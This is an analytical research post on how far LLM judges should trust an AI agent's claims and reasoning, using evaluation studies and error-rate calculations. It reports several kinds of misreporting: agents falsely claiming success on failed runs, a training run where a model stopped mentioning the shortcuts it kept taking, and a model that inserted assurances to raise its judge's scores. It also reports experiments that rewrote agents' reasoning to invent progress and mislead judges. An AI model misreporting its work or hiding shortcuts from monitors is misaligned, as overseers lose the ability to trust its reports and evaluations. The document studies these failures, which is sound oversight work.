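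Suppose that 60 of an agent's 100 runs succeed and that it claims success in 46% of its failures, as in the airline and retail settings. Advani sorted only the failed runs, so we also have to assume a rate of claims among successes, here 95%. The agent is then about 2.1 times as likely to claim success when it succeeds as when it fails (0.95 ÷ 0.46). It makes 57 true claims and about 18 false ones, so an evaluator who believes every claim passes about 75 runs when only 60 succeeded. A claim raises the odds that a run succeeded from 1.5 to about 3.1, or the probability from 60% to about 76%.

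With telecom's 3% in place of 46%, the ratio is about 32. The evaluator then passes 58 runs, and 98% of them are good. (The 32 is rough. With only 15 false successes to go on, anything from about 17 to 46 would be consistent with the data.)

At least in the first case, a missing claim of success is stronger evidence than a claim. Only 3 successes end without a claim, compared with about 22 failures, so a missing claim lowers the chance of success from 60% to 12%. The weight a claim deserves also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If harder work cut the same agent's successes to 10 runs in 100, fewer than a fifth of its claims would be true.

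A few studies include enough data to calculate the ratio without assuming the 95%. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents controlled robot arms by writing code, then stated whether they had succeeded. Advani also analyzed AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, where agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish.

| Agents | Claims success when it succeeded | Claims success when it failed | Likelihood ratio |
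|---|---|---|---|
| *CodeActionBench*, first agent | 98.2% (54 of 55) | 15.0% | 6.5 |
| *CodeActionBench*, second agent | 97.3% (36 of 37) | 34.2% | 2.8 |
| *CodeActionBench*, third agent | 88.2% (30 of 34) | 26.8% | 3.3 |
| AppWorld, agents that sometimes record "fail" | 100% | 75.8% | 1.3 |

Judging by the robot figures, 95% seems a reasonable assumption, though each figure is based on a few dozen attempts. The AppWorld ratio is calculated from Advani's published counts. It leaves out runs that stopped without recording anything, and it covers old models such as GPT-4o. Two other agent designs in AppWorld recorded "success" every time they finished, so their ratio is exactly 1.

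Newer agents can come close to that. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers altered websites to make tasks harder, sometimes by forging a message that an action had worked. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared at least 99% of the altered runs complete, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% complete, but 55% and 58% of those had failed, so declaring success less often didn't make their declarations more reliable.

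In *RUIBench* (2026), another set of robot tasks, the agent program Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9%. Even if they claimed completion after every success, a claim would be only 1.2 times as likely after a success as after a failure for Claude Code, and 1.4 times for Codex. A check that used only the last images the agent had already received recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, so most were avoidable.

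### When more information makes an evaluator worse

A weak claim is still evidence, and more evidence never makes an ideal reasoner less accurate on average. Before reading the agent's account, such a reasoner gives whichever verdict is more likely to be right. After reading it, the reasoner switches only if the other verdict has become more likely. It will sometimes switch wrongly, but on average its switches correct at least as many mistakes as they introduce. On this view, blinding an evaluator can't make its verdicts more accurate and may make them less so.

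The argument holds only if the evaluator knows how much each piece of evidence is worth. In the earlier example of 100 runs with 60 successes, suppose the evaluator can also check the database for a record. It finds one after 95% of successes and, because some records are wrong or incomplete, after 10% of failures. If it relies on the record alone, it rejects 3 good runs and passes 4 bad ones, for a total of 7 mistakes.

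Now the evaluator also sees the agent's claims, which have a true ratio of 2.1, assuming that the claims and the records go wrong independently. If a run has a claim but no record, the chance of success is only 15%, so an ideal reasoner still fails it. No claim is strong enough to change a verdict here, so the reasoner makes the same 7 mistakes as before. An evaluator that treats the claims as if they were as reliable as telecom's, with a ratio of 32, puts the chance for that run at 73% and passes it. It ends up following the claim whatever the database contains and makes about 21 mistakes, so it would do better blinded.

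We need data to tell whether LLM judges resemble the second evaluator. Advani gave about 300 of the tau2-bench runs to five judges and asked whether the agent had completed the task and how confident the judge was. The measure was *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspect than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect judge scores 1.

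Advani tried a checklist, an instruction to go through the run turn by turn, a version without the agent's prose and, for three of the judges, a version that included the benchmark's list of expected actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score of any judge, 0.640, when Advani deleted the agent's closing message. It scored 0.576 with the message in place.

Advani's explanation is that judges take confident closing language as evidence of completion. In a small, direct test of this, GPT-4o rewrote the last messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success and left the rest of each run unchanged. Among the 45 runs with an explicit admission of failure, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11. The rewriting removed a true admission and added a false claim, so the 11 changes can't all be attributed to the claim. Such effects are easier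 to separate in experiments that show or hide the agent's reasoning and change nothing else.

Simple programs did much better than the judges. Advani trained several to recognize false successes from the words and word pairs in a run, and they scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training data. If a company had people review the 10% of its runs that one such program picked, those runs would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% if the best judge picked them. About half of the program's picks would be false alarms.

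Advani used a search for phrases such as "successfully" to define the false successes, so a program could score well partly by rediscovering that search. But programs trained without the closing message did almost as well (0.924 against 0.934, on an easier version of the test), which suggests that most of their success was real. Programs trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only about 0.69. Adding 50 labeled examples of each kind from the new setting raised the score to 0.79, and adding 100 raised it to 0.83. Unlike the judges, the programs had a set of runs with known results from which to learn how much weight to give each phrase.

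All five judges are old models, and a current one can do better with a narrower question. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra coding agents' reports along with the logs. When they simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7% of those they had identified. When they had it check the claims one at a time against the log, guided by a list of common faults, it caught 87.0%, and 91% of its flags were correct. The model and the evidence were the same both times, so the gain came from the method. The two studies don't conflict, because checking a claim against a log is easier than deciding whether a whole task succeeded.

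### Two equal agents, 15 points apart

An evaluator that gives claims too much weight inflates some agents' scores more than others'. The judged success rate is *R*·*p* + *F*·(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true success rate, *R* is recall and *F* is the false positive rate.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 40% of runs, and an evaluator passes 85% of the successes of both. The evaluator rejects every failure that the agents admit but passes half of those they report as successes. The first agent writes cautiously and claims success in 30% of its failures, so *F* is 0.15. The second writes more confidently and claims success in 80% of its failures, so *F* is 0.40. Claim rates this far apart are realistic, since Advani's models ranged from 13% to 79%.

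The first agent's judged success rate is 0.85 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.6, or 43%. The second's is 0.85 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 0.6, or 58%. The agents are equally good at the work, and the second scores 15 points higher on the leaderboard only because of how they describe their failures. If the second agent really succeeded in only 7% of runs, its judged rate would still match the first's 43%.

Anyone who knows *R* and *F* can undo the distortion by solving the formula for *p*:

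*p* = (judged success rate − *F*) ÷ (*R* − *F*)

This gives (0.43 − 0.15) ÷ 0.70 for the first agent and (0.58 − 0.40) ÷ 0.45 for the second. Both equal 0.40, as they should.

*F* depends on both the evaluator and the agent, but people tend to measure it only once. A developer who measures the evaluator's error rates on the cautious agent and applies them to the confident one gets (0.58 − 0.15) ÷ 0.70, or 61%. This correction widens the gap between the two agents from 15 points to 21.

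Measuring *F* separately for each agent requires many runs that have been independently confirmed as failures. If an evaluator passes 20 of 50 such runs, the best estimate of *F* is 0.40, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. When the correction uses the two ends of that range, the confident agent's true success rate could be anywhere from 14% to 54%.

This gets worse as *F* approaches *R*, because the formula divides by the difference between them. If an evaluator passes 85% of successes and 80% of failures, a one-point error in the judged rate becomes a 20-point error in the formula's result. The error rates also change, since a new version of the agent may write differently and a new mix of tasks may produce failures that are easier or harder to spot.

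### What training does to the account

The argument that an ideal reasoner should see everything also assumes that the agent's behavior is fixed. That assumption fails when the evaluator's verdict is used as a reward in training.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model mentioned shortcuts less but kept taking them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

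This was a small run that did not feed into any released model. In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

This calculation assumes that a model that takes no shortcut never writes that it took one. When training began, a run without a shortcut was about 9 times (1 ÷ 0.112) as likely as a run with one to produce reasoning that mentioned no shortcut. By the end of training, this likelihood ratio had fallen to less than 3 (1 ÷ 0.364). An evaluator that had learned at the start how far to trust such reasoning would have trusted it far too much by the end.

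Training can also teach a model to add reassurance. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict what software tools would return. It began inserting assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI traced false claims by its model o3 about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, the GPT-5.6 models, which came out after that change, still claimed to have finished 48.4% of the reviews they had left incomplete.

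## Does seeing the agent's reasoning make a judge pass more failures?

Often it does, but the effect depends on the judge and on who wrote the reasoning. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had language models judge the same answers to factual questions with and without the reasoning that led to them. Qwen3-8B, a small model, passed about 50% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 86% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, seeing the reasoning lowered the rate from 29% to 8%.

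Claude passed fewer failures after reading the reasoning, but it also rejected many more correct answers, and its recall fell from 91% to 56%. This is not clear evidence for showing judges everything, because a judge that becomes stricter about all answers will pass fewer failures even if it is no better at recognizing them.

### Strictness and discrimination

Suppose a judge scores each piece of work on how likely it is to be right, and passes anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the judge more lenient, so it passes more failures and more successes, and raising it does the reverse. Moving the threshold doesn't improve the judge's *discrimination*, its ability to tell successes from failures, which depends on how much the scores of the two groups overlap.

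A single error rate can hide this. At Mohammadi's simulated refund desk, a model with 8 billion parameters flagged 99% of the runs with a planted fault, but it also flagged all 100 runs without one. A larger model read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. It can't have detected those faults, because it read the same text in the fault-free versions of the runs and flagged them just as often. Mohammadi recommends pairing each faulty run with the clean run it was made from and subtracting one flag rate from the other.

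Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, has a separate measure for each of the two properties:

discrimination: *d′* = *z*(recall) − *z*(false positive rate)

strictness: *c* = −½ × [*z*(recall) + *z*(false positive rate)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A judge that passes 84% of successes and 50% of failures has a *d′* of 1. If its threshold drops by half a standard deviation, it passes 93% of successes and 69% of failures, but *d′* is still 1. A judge that passes 84% of successes and 16% of failures has a *d′* of 2.

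### The same answers with and without reasoning

Tu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of four datasets, two of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. One model wrote out its reasoning and a short answer to each question, and up to ten models, including that one, judged the answer. To determine which answers were actually correct, the team had another model compare each one with the reference answer.

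The paper reports wrongly passed answers as a share of all answers, whereas a false positive rate is their share of the wrong answers. On Natural Questions, one of the factual sets, 23.2% of the answers Qwen3-8B wrote were correct and 76.8% were wrong. When Qwen3-8B judged these answers without the reasoning, the wrong answers it passed made up 38.2% of all answers, so its false positive rate was 49.7% (38.2 / 76.8). The table gives the converted rates for six of the ten judges, with *d′* calculated from them.

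| Judge | Wrong answers passed, without → with reasoning | Correct answers passed, without → with reasoning | *d′*, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 75% → 85% | 1.54 → 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% → 74% | 94% → 94% | 1.35 → 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
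| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

The first three judges became more lenient toward wrong answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude became stricter, and GPT-4o changed little. None of the ten judges became better at telling right from wrong by this measure. The set had only 116 correct answers, so chance could explain the fall in *d′* for any one judge.

Tu and colleagues are more positive about the stronger judges, noting that Claude's verdicts matched the truth 84.0% of the time with the reasoning, up from 75.8% without it. Claude's accuracy rose on this set because it rejected more answers of every kind, and more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same error rates would give an accuracy of 81% without the reasoning and 74% with it.

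The researchers ran a test of this kind themselves, with 70 correct and 70 incorrect answers to competition mathematics problems. Five of the six judges were less accurate when they saw the reasoning, though for Claude and DeepSeek-V3.1 the drop was only about two points. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 56.4%. Accuracy rose only for the small Llama 3.1 8B, from 52.9% to 63.6%.

When most answers are right, a judge can become more accurate just by being more lenient. Qwen3-8B solved 94% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so a judge that passed every answer would have been right 94% of the time. When the same model judged those answers, its accuracy rose from 75.2% without the reasoning to 94.6% with it, but it also passed 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12.

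The reasoning behind a wrong answer can mislead a judge because everything after the first mistake may follow sensibly from it. When Qwen3-8B was asked about the woman in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns", it placed the song on the wrong album, then built a coherent story around the wrong person. Reasoning can also help a judge spot a mistake. When Qwen3-8B was asked when Toyota first came to the United States, it answered 1958, but its reasoning included a note that some sources might give 1957, the correct year.

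### When a better writer supplies the reasoning

All six judges that Tu and colleagues tested became more lenient when they saw DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning along with its answers. The answers were to questions from Natural Questions, and 46.4% were correct. GPT-4o passed 87% of the wrong answers when it saw the reasoning and 17% when it didn't. When DeepSeek-V3.1 judged its own answers, seeing the reasoning raised the share of wrong answers it passed from 18% to 94%.

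Claude had become very strict when shown Qwen3-8B's reasoning, but in this case it went from passing 12% of the wrong answers to passing 63%. Its recall also fell, from 92% to 78%, so the reasoning made it worse at recognizing both right and wrong answers. A change of threshold can't explain this, because it would reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

The authors suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. It may also matter that Qwen3-8B's reasoning expresses doubt, such as "Hmm. Maybe the answer is 1958." The judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, and doubts in the reasoning are a good reason to reply "uncertain". If those doubts did influence the judges, the findings for Qwen3-8B's reasoning may not apply to the summaries that Anthropic and OpenAI provide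 instead of raw reasoning, since a summary can leave the doubts out.

The team inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, including one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, to find out what the judges were responding to. The answers stayed the same, so an ideal judge would have ignored the additions. With the sentences at the start, the share of answers that Qwen3-8B passed fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, GPT-4o's share fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%. Since 44.8% of the answers were correct, DeepSeek-V3.1 must have rejected nearly all the correct ones.

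The same sentences had less effect when placed at the end of the reasoning, where Qwen3-8B still passed 86.0% of answers and GPT-4o 39.2%. The team also made the sentences false, for instance by saying that the Earth orbits the Sun in 100 days. Most judges then passed even fewer answers, but making more of the sentences false did not consistently lower the pass rate further. GPT-4o passed 13.4% of answers when one of the four sentences was false and 23.4% when all four were.

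The judges were clearly reading the reasoning and reacting to whether it was coherent and accurate. But an incoherent or false passage that has nothing to do with the question is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. People may react similarly to a report that opens with an irrelevant remark about astronomy. Agents don't usually write such reports, so the test is better evidence of how judges work than of how often they go wrong in practice.

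More importantly, the study's judges had to give a verdict immediately, without reasoning of their own. A judge that could first work out the answer, or check the agent's argument line by line, might make better use of what it read. The judges could also check the agent's reasoning only against their own knowledge, whereas an evaluator of an agent's work usually has some independent evidence, such as screenshots.

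### Explanations that compete with a picture

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave judges such evidence. Each of 14 models saw an image (such as a medical scan or a chart), a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was right. For 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones, the researchers kept each answer fixed and varied the explanation.

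| What came with the answer | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| The reasoning that produced the answer | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| A plain justification written afterwards | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| An argument written to persuade | 70.1% | 87.4% |

The judges became more lenient on average, with mean *c* falling by about 0.4 for each kind of explanation. Discrimination hardly changed, as *d′* rose by only 0.04 to 0.09 and the margin of error included zero. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because accuracy on correct answers rose almost enough to offset the drop on wrong ones. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would probably have missed that the judges were passing far more wrong answers.

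Explanations also reversed some of the firmest rejections. When judges had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, adding one led them to accept it in 36% to 39% of cases. Adding empty filler text instead led them to accept it in only 10%. Explanations borrowed from a different question made all 14 judges stricter. So extra text has to support the answer to make judges lenient.

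The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, from flattery to threats, and misled the judges no more than plain justifications did. Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each technique produced, and the ratings did not correlate with how far the judges were misled. Arguments that used threats and arguments packed with information were at opposite ends of the ratings but had about the same effect.

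Two of the newer judges behaved differently. Explanations barely affected Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Luna passed fewer wrong answers when it saw an explanation, and its *d′* rose by 0.22 to 0.50. That improvement may not come from the content of the explanations, because its *d′* also rose by 0.29 when the explanation was empty filler. On a second set of images, explanations made Luna more lenient, like the others.

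The judges' inability to answer the questions doesn't fully explain the effect either. On a separate set of 70 easy questions, the judges answered an average of 93.2% correctly themselves. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers shown without an explanation and 77% of those shown with a persuasive one. GPT-5.4 mini could answer 98.5% of these questions, but persuasive explanations still cut its rejection rate by 7.2 percentage points.

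The researchers set the judges' own reasoning to the lowest level available, a limitation this study shares with Tu and colleagues' work. Even when they asked judges to reason before the verdict, explanations still raised the scores of wrong answers. Telling judges to be conservative about accepting an answer raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by 25% in relative terms across ten judges. The effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 percentage points for one model to a loss of one point for another.

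### How accurate are judges of web agents?

A judge has to decide whether a web agent's run succeeded from dozens of actions and screenshots. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 LLM judges with labels that six experts gave to 1,302 such runs. Two experts labeled each run in a sample, and they agreed on whether it had succeeded 89.3% of the time.

No judge had a *precision* above 70%, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each judge passed had failed. Precision depends on the agent's success rate as well as on the judge. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. If 30 of an agent's 100 runs had succeeded, a judge with these figures would have passed about 25 of the successful runs and 11 of the failed ones, a false positive rate of about 15%.

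Errors on this scale can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, a benchmark that includes shopping and forum sites, the experts found that the agent built on GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3% of runs and the one built on Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. A GPT-4o judge reversed the order, putting them at 50.0% and 52.6%. The benchmark's own automatic rules also reversed it, but by being too harsh, putting them at 25.6% and 29.5%. The rules often reject good work over trivial differences, such as a reply in a full sentence when the rule expects only the name of a national park.

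Lù and colleagues traced some of the judges' mistakes to the agent's reasoning. In one run, the agent had to filter a list by an ID number. After several failed attempts it wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim in its own reasoning and passed the run. In another, the user wanted the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened an item from the first row but described it in its reasoning as the right one, and the judge agreed.

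These cases show that judges can accept false reasoning, but the benchmark can't show how often such reasoning changes a verdict, because the researchers didn't run the same judges with the reasoning removed. The experts also read the agents' reasoning before labeling the runs. If the agents' reasoning swayed them, some labels are also wrong, probably in the agents' favor.

Newer judges make fewer false passes on the same kind of run, but their recall is apparently much lower. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) repeated the AgentRewardBench test with judges that received the final page in text form and up to 400 characters of the agent's reasoning at each step. General-purpose language models reached a precision of 77% to 89%, but a recall of only 35% to 65%. By contrast, Kev-4B, a small model built to return quick decisions, had a precision of 65.3% and a recall of 88.0%. Much of the gap between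 the 2025 and 2026 results could therefore come from a stricter threshold for passing a run rather than a better ability to tell successes from failures.

False positive rates in other recent studies are similar to or higher than those of the 2025 judges. *VeriCUA* (2026) tested agents that operate phones, desktop computers and scientific software. It reports that a judge able to read images wrongly passed 15.4%, 27.9% and 24.8% of failed runs in its three environments, with a recall of 60% to 75%.

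*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. Its system wrongly passed between 1% and 8% of failures, while an older judge called WebVoyager passed at least 45% and one called WebJudge at least 22%. WebVoyager is given the agent's final answer and WebJudge isn't, but that may not explain the difference between them, because they also use different models and WebVoyager gets no record of the agent's actions.

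The new system reads the agent's actions, its final answer, and the screenshots most relevant to each requirement of the task. The screenshots take precedence when they contradict the agent. Rosset and colleagues credit the combined design for the improvement, although their judge also runs on a newer model than the other two. Still, a judge can evidently read an agent's claims without passing a large share of failures.

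### Rewriting an agent's reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* isolates the effect of a web agent's reasoning on its judges. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the agent's reasoning at each step of 800 runs, covering 659 tasks. They left the actions and screenshots alone, so each run's success or failure was unchanged. Nine models judged both versions.

Two kinds of rewrite changed only the style, making the agent sound either confident and competent or careful and reflective. The other three changed the content by adding progress the agent had not made, attributing its difficulties to website faults that did not exist, or quietly redefining the task so that what the agent had done would count. For instance, a search for black shoes became a search that had already brought up the right products.

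Inventing progress had the largest effect, raising the false positive rates of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, a smaller open model, by 20 to 30 percentage points. Confident style alone typically added 5 to 10 points, and reflective style added less. The stronger judges were harder to mislead, but invented progress still raised o4-mini's false positive rate by 7.5 points, and blaming the website raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 7.8.

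The paper's abstract reports a relative increase of up to 90%. GPT-4o passed 29.2% of failed runs with the original reasoning and about 56% with invented progress, a rise of 27.3 percentage points, or 93.8% in relative terms. Relative figures can also make a robust judge look fragile. The rise for o4-mini was much smaller in percentage points but amounts to 117%, because its false positive rate started at only 6.4%.

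When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written descriptions, invented progress still raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 17.5 points, so misreading screenshots isn't the main problem. In their explanations, judges sometimes accepted the agent's claims without checking its actions, and sometimes treated thorough effort as completion. One judge passed a run in which the agent never found the sale price the user had asked for, after a rewrite of its reasoning stressed how rigorous its analysis had been.

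A further experiment used live agents instead of rewritten runs. The researchers gave the same 50 web tasks to two agents, both built on GPT-5-mini. They told one to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play problems down. The two agents succeeded almost equally often, but the judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate, GLM-4.1V by 19.6 percentage points and GPT-4o by 22.9. Some of this must be ordinary leniency, since both judges wrongly passed about 30% of failures even when the reasoning was unaltered. But they also rated the confident agent well above the plain one. Fifty tasks is a small sample, and the instructions could have changed what the agents did as well as what they wrote, so the experiment with rewritten runs is stronger evidence.

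### Warnings, checklists and more thinking

Telling a judge not to trust the agent's reasoning helps only somewhat. With this warning, invented claims of progress raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 18 points instead of 27. The rise shrank from about 7.5 points to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B, the most lenient of the nine judges. *Gaming the Judge* also had judges list the task's requirements and check the run against them, which helped some judges but less consistently than the warning did.

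Giving the judges more computing time helped modestly. When GPT-4o judged each run 32 times and the majority decided, invented progress still caused a relative rise of about 84% in its false positive rate, compared with nearly 93% when it voted four times. Voting can cancel out random errors, but if a false claim misleads a judge most of the time, it will also mislead the majority. Increasing Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (word fragments) cut the relative rise from 36% to 22%. When the agent's reasoning relied only on a confident style, the benefit faded at the larger budgets.

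The measures that made judges harder to mislead also made them reject more good work. When the reasoning was removed or a strong warning was added, the rewriting reversed up to 30% to 40% fewer verdicts, but recall fell by 10 to 20 points. The researchers conclude that the measures mostly make judges stricter without making them better at distinguishing real from invented progress. That seems a fair reading of the overall pattern, though a warning that tells the judge to rely on screenshots could in principle also help it make that distinction.

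### What ordinary reasoning is worth

Persuasive rewriting shows what could go wrong, but whether to blind a judge today also depends on what happens when the agent's reasoning is unaltered. When the same researchers removed the original reasoning from the web runs, most judges did worse. Recall for o4-mini fell by 13 points. Precision hardly improved, so the judges were not rejecting many more failures.

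The published error rates imply that 440 of the 800 runs had succeeded and 360 had failed. When o4-mini could see the reasoning, it correctly passed 353 runs and wrongly passed 23. A 13-point drop in recall means rejecting about 57 more successful runs. If precision stayed the same, the judge would also have wrongly passed about four fewer failed runs, which is a poor trade for almost any purpose.

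These results look very different from those for factual questions, where reasoning led the weaker judges to pass many more wrong answers. The likely reason is that a list of web actions, unlike a short answer, often doesn't make sense on its own. A log may record only that the agent clicked on element 147, and without the reasoning a judge may not be able to tell what the agent was doing or why. Screenshots also limit the harm from false reasoning, at least for judges that look at them carefully.

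However, the figure of 57 may overstate the benefit. For 500 of the 800 runs, the researchers had no human labels and treated GPT-5's verdicts as correct. GPT-5 had seen the original reasoning when it made those verdicts, so a judge that reads the same reasoning may agree with it partly because the same text influenced both. The researchers compared GPT-5 with a person on 50 tasks and found perfect agreement, but the scores they published for the other models imply that at most four of those 50 runs had succeeded. That is too few to show how well GPT-5 recognizes success, which recall depends on.

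Ordinary and persuasive reasoning differ mainly in how they describe failed runs. An agent's ordinary reasoning often mentions repeated attempts and missing buttons when a run fails, which gives a judge some information about whether the run succeeded. If the agent invents progress, its failures read like successes, and the judge loses that information whatever threshold it uses. Confident wording that adds no false claims does less harm, which fits Cai and colleagues' finding that rhetoric added nothing to a plain explanation. In their study, explanations for wrong answers were harmful because they supported the wrong answer, whether the wording was polite or forceful.

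An agent's reasoning can lead judges to pass more failures even when the agent doesn't intend to deceive them. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote its reasoning to answer questions, and judges accepted its wrong answers about as readily as if it had been trying to persuade them. Agents can also sincerely report progress they haven't made, as the many false reports of success in customer-service runs suggest.

The harm from invented progress depends on the judge. If every failed run contained it, o4-mini would wrongly pass about 27 more of the 360 failures, which is fewer than the 57 additional successes it would wrongly reject without seeing the reasoning. GPT-4o would wrongly pass about 98 more failures. Even 27 could be too many for a developer who uses the verdicts to train an agent or release its work, because that developer may consider one wrongly passed failure worse than several wrongly rejected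 successes.

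## Does a description of a code change alter how the change is judged?

An evaluator may need a web agent's reasoning to interpret its clicks, but it needs a coding agent's reasoning less, because the diff is the finished product and the evaluator can read every line. Even so, a few words about the code can change an LLM judge's verdict. In the experiments so far, they have mostly changed how strict the judge is and have had much less effect on how well it tells good code from bad.

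Programmers save their edits in batches called commits, each with a *commit message*, a short note on what the edits do. To add commits to a shared project, a programmer opens a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to review and accept them, and introduces it with a *pull request description*. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) reviewed 22 guides to writing these descriptions and found eight recommended elements. Four concern the change itself: its purpose, the reason for it, an explanation of the code and an account of how the author tested it. The others are a link to the reported problem, screenshots, the kind of feedback the author wants and the best order for reading the files.

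An evaluator may also receive the comments inside the diff, any tests the agent wrote, and the *repository* (all the project's files and their history). A diff usually includes only a few unchanged lines around each edit, so a reviewer may need the repository to notice that an edit breaks something elsewhere. For this reason, *LAURA* (2025), a system that writes code reviews, gives its model the description, the commit message and extra surrounding code.

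Extra context doesn't always help, even when it is accurate. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests, and they reviewed worse when the prompt included surrounding code than when it contained only the diff. According to the paper, this is probably because models lose track of which lines have changed. None of the models found more than 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised.

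Letting the evaluator search the repository may work better. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), evaluators decided whether an agent's *patch* (a diff offered as a fix) was equivalent to a known correct one. Those that answered in a single call were right 80% to 87% of the time, and the paper concludes that many cases require reading code beyond the patch. Some errors occurred because evaluators that couldn't see a library function's source guessed what it did from its name, a kind of description that nobody can easily remove.

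### A reviewer told that the code is safe

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, measured how much a reviewer's verdict depends on what it is told about the code beforehand. They took 247 files with known security vulnerabilities and 250 repaired files from real projects. The median repair was five lines. Six models looked for vulnerabilities in all 497 files under five sets of instructions: one neutral, two suggesting or asserting that the code was vulnerable, and two suggesting or asserting that it was secure.

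The table compares the neutral instructions with the firm assertion that the code was secure. The last column is the sum of the two rates minus 100. A reviewer that flags both kinds of file equally often scores 0, and a perfect reviewer scores 100.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral → told secure | Repaired files cleared, neutral → told secure | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 3.2% → 98.0% | 0.4 → 1.6 |
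| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% → 8.5% | 31.6% → 94.8% | 0.0 → 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% → 53.8% | 4.8% → 50.8% | 1.6 → 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% → 79.4% | 7.2% → 33.6% | 2.7 → 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | 4.3% → 45.1% | 1.7 → 20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | 12.0% → 28.8% | 7.7 → 17.6 |

The first column alone overstates how well GPT-4o-mini reviewed code under neutral instructions, because it also flagged 96.8% of the repaired files. Adding one sentence moved it from calling nearly everything vulnerable to calling nearly everything safe, and it could barely tell the two kinds of file apart in either case.

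The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the other models. In the standard-deviation units used for *d′* and *c*, the assurance moved the threshold by about 3.8 for GPT-4o-mini, 1.4 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.6 for Opus 4.5, while *d′* rose by only 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The larger gains in the last column arose partly because these models flagged almost every file without the assurance, which left little room for a difference between good and bad files to show. With the assurance, they flagged fewer files, which left more room.

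The raw rates also make the newer models look worse than they are, because a repaired file can contain other bugs. The researchers checked 240 of the flags on repaired files and found that 25% pointed to a real, unrelated defect. The share was 57.5% for Opus 4.5.

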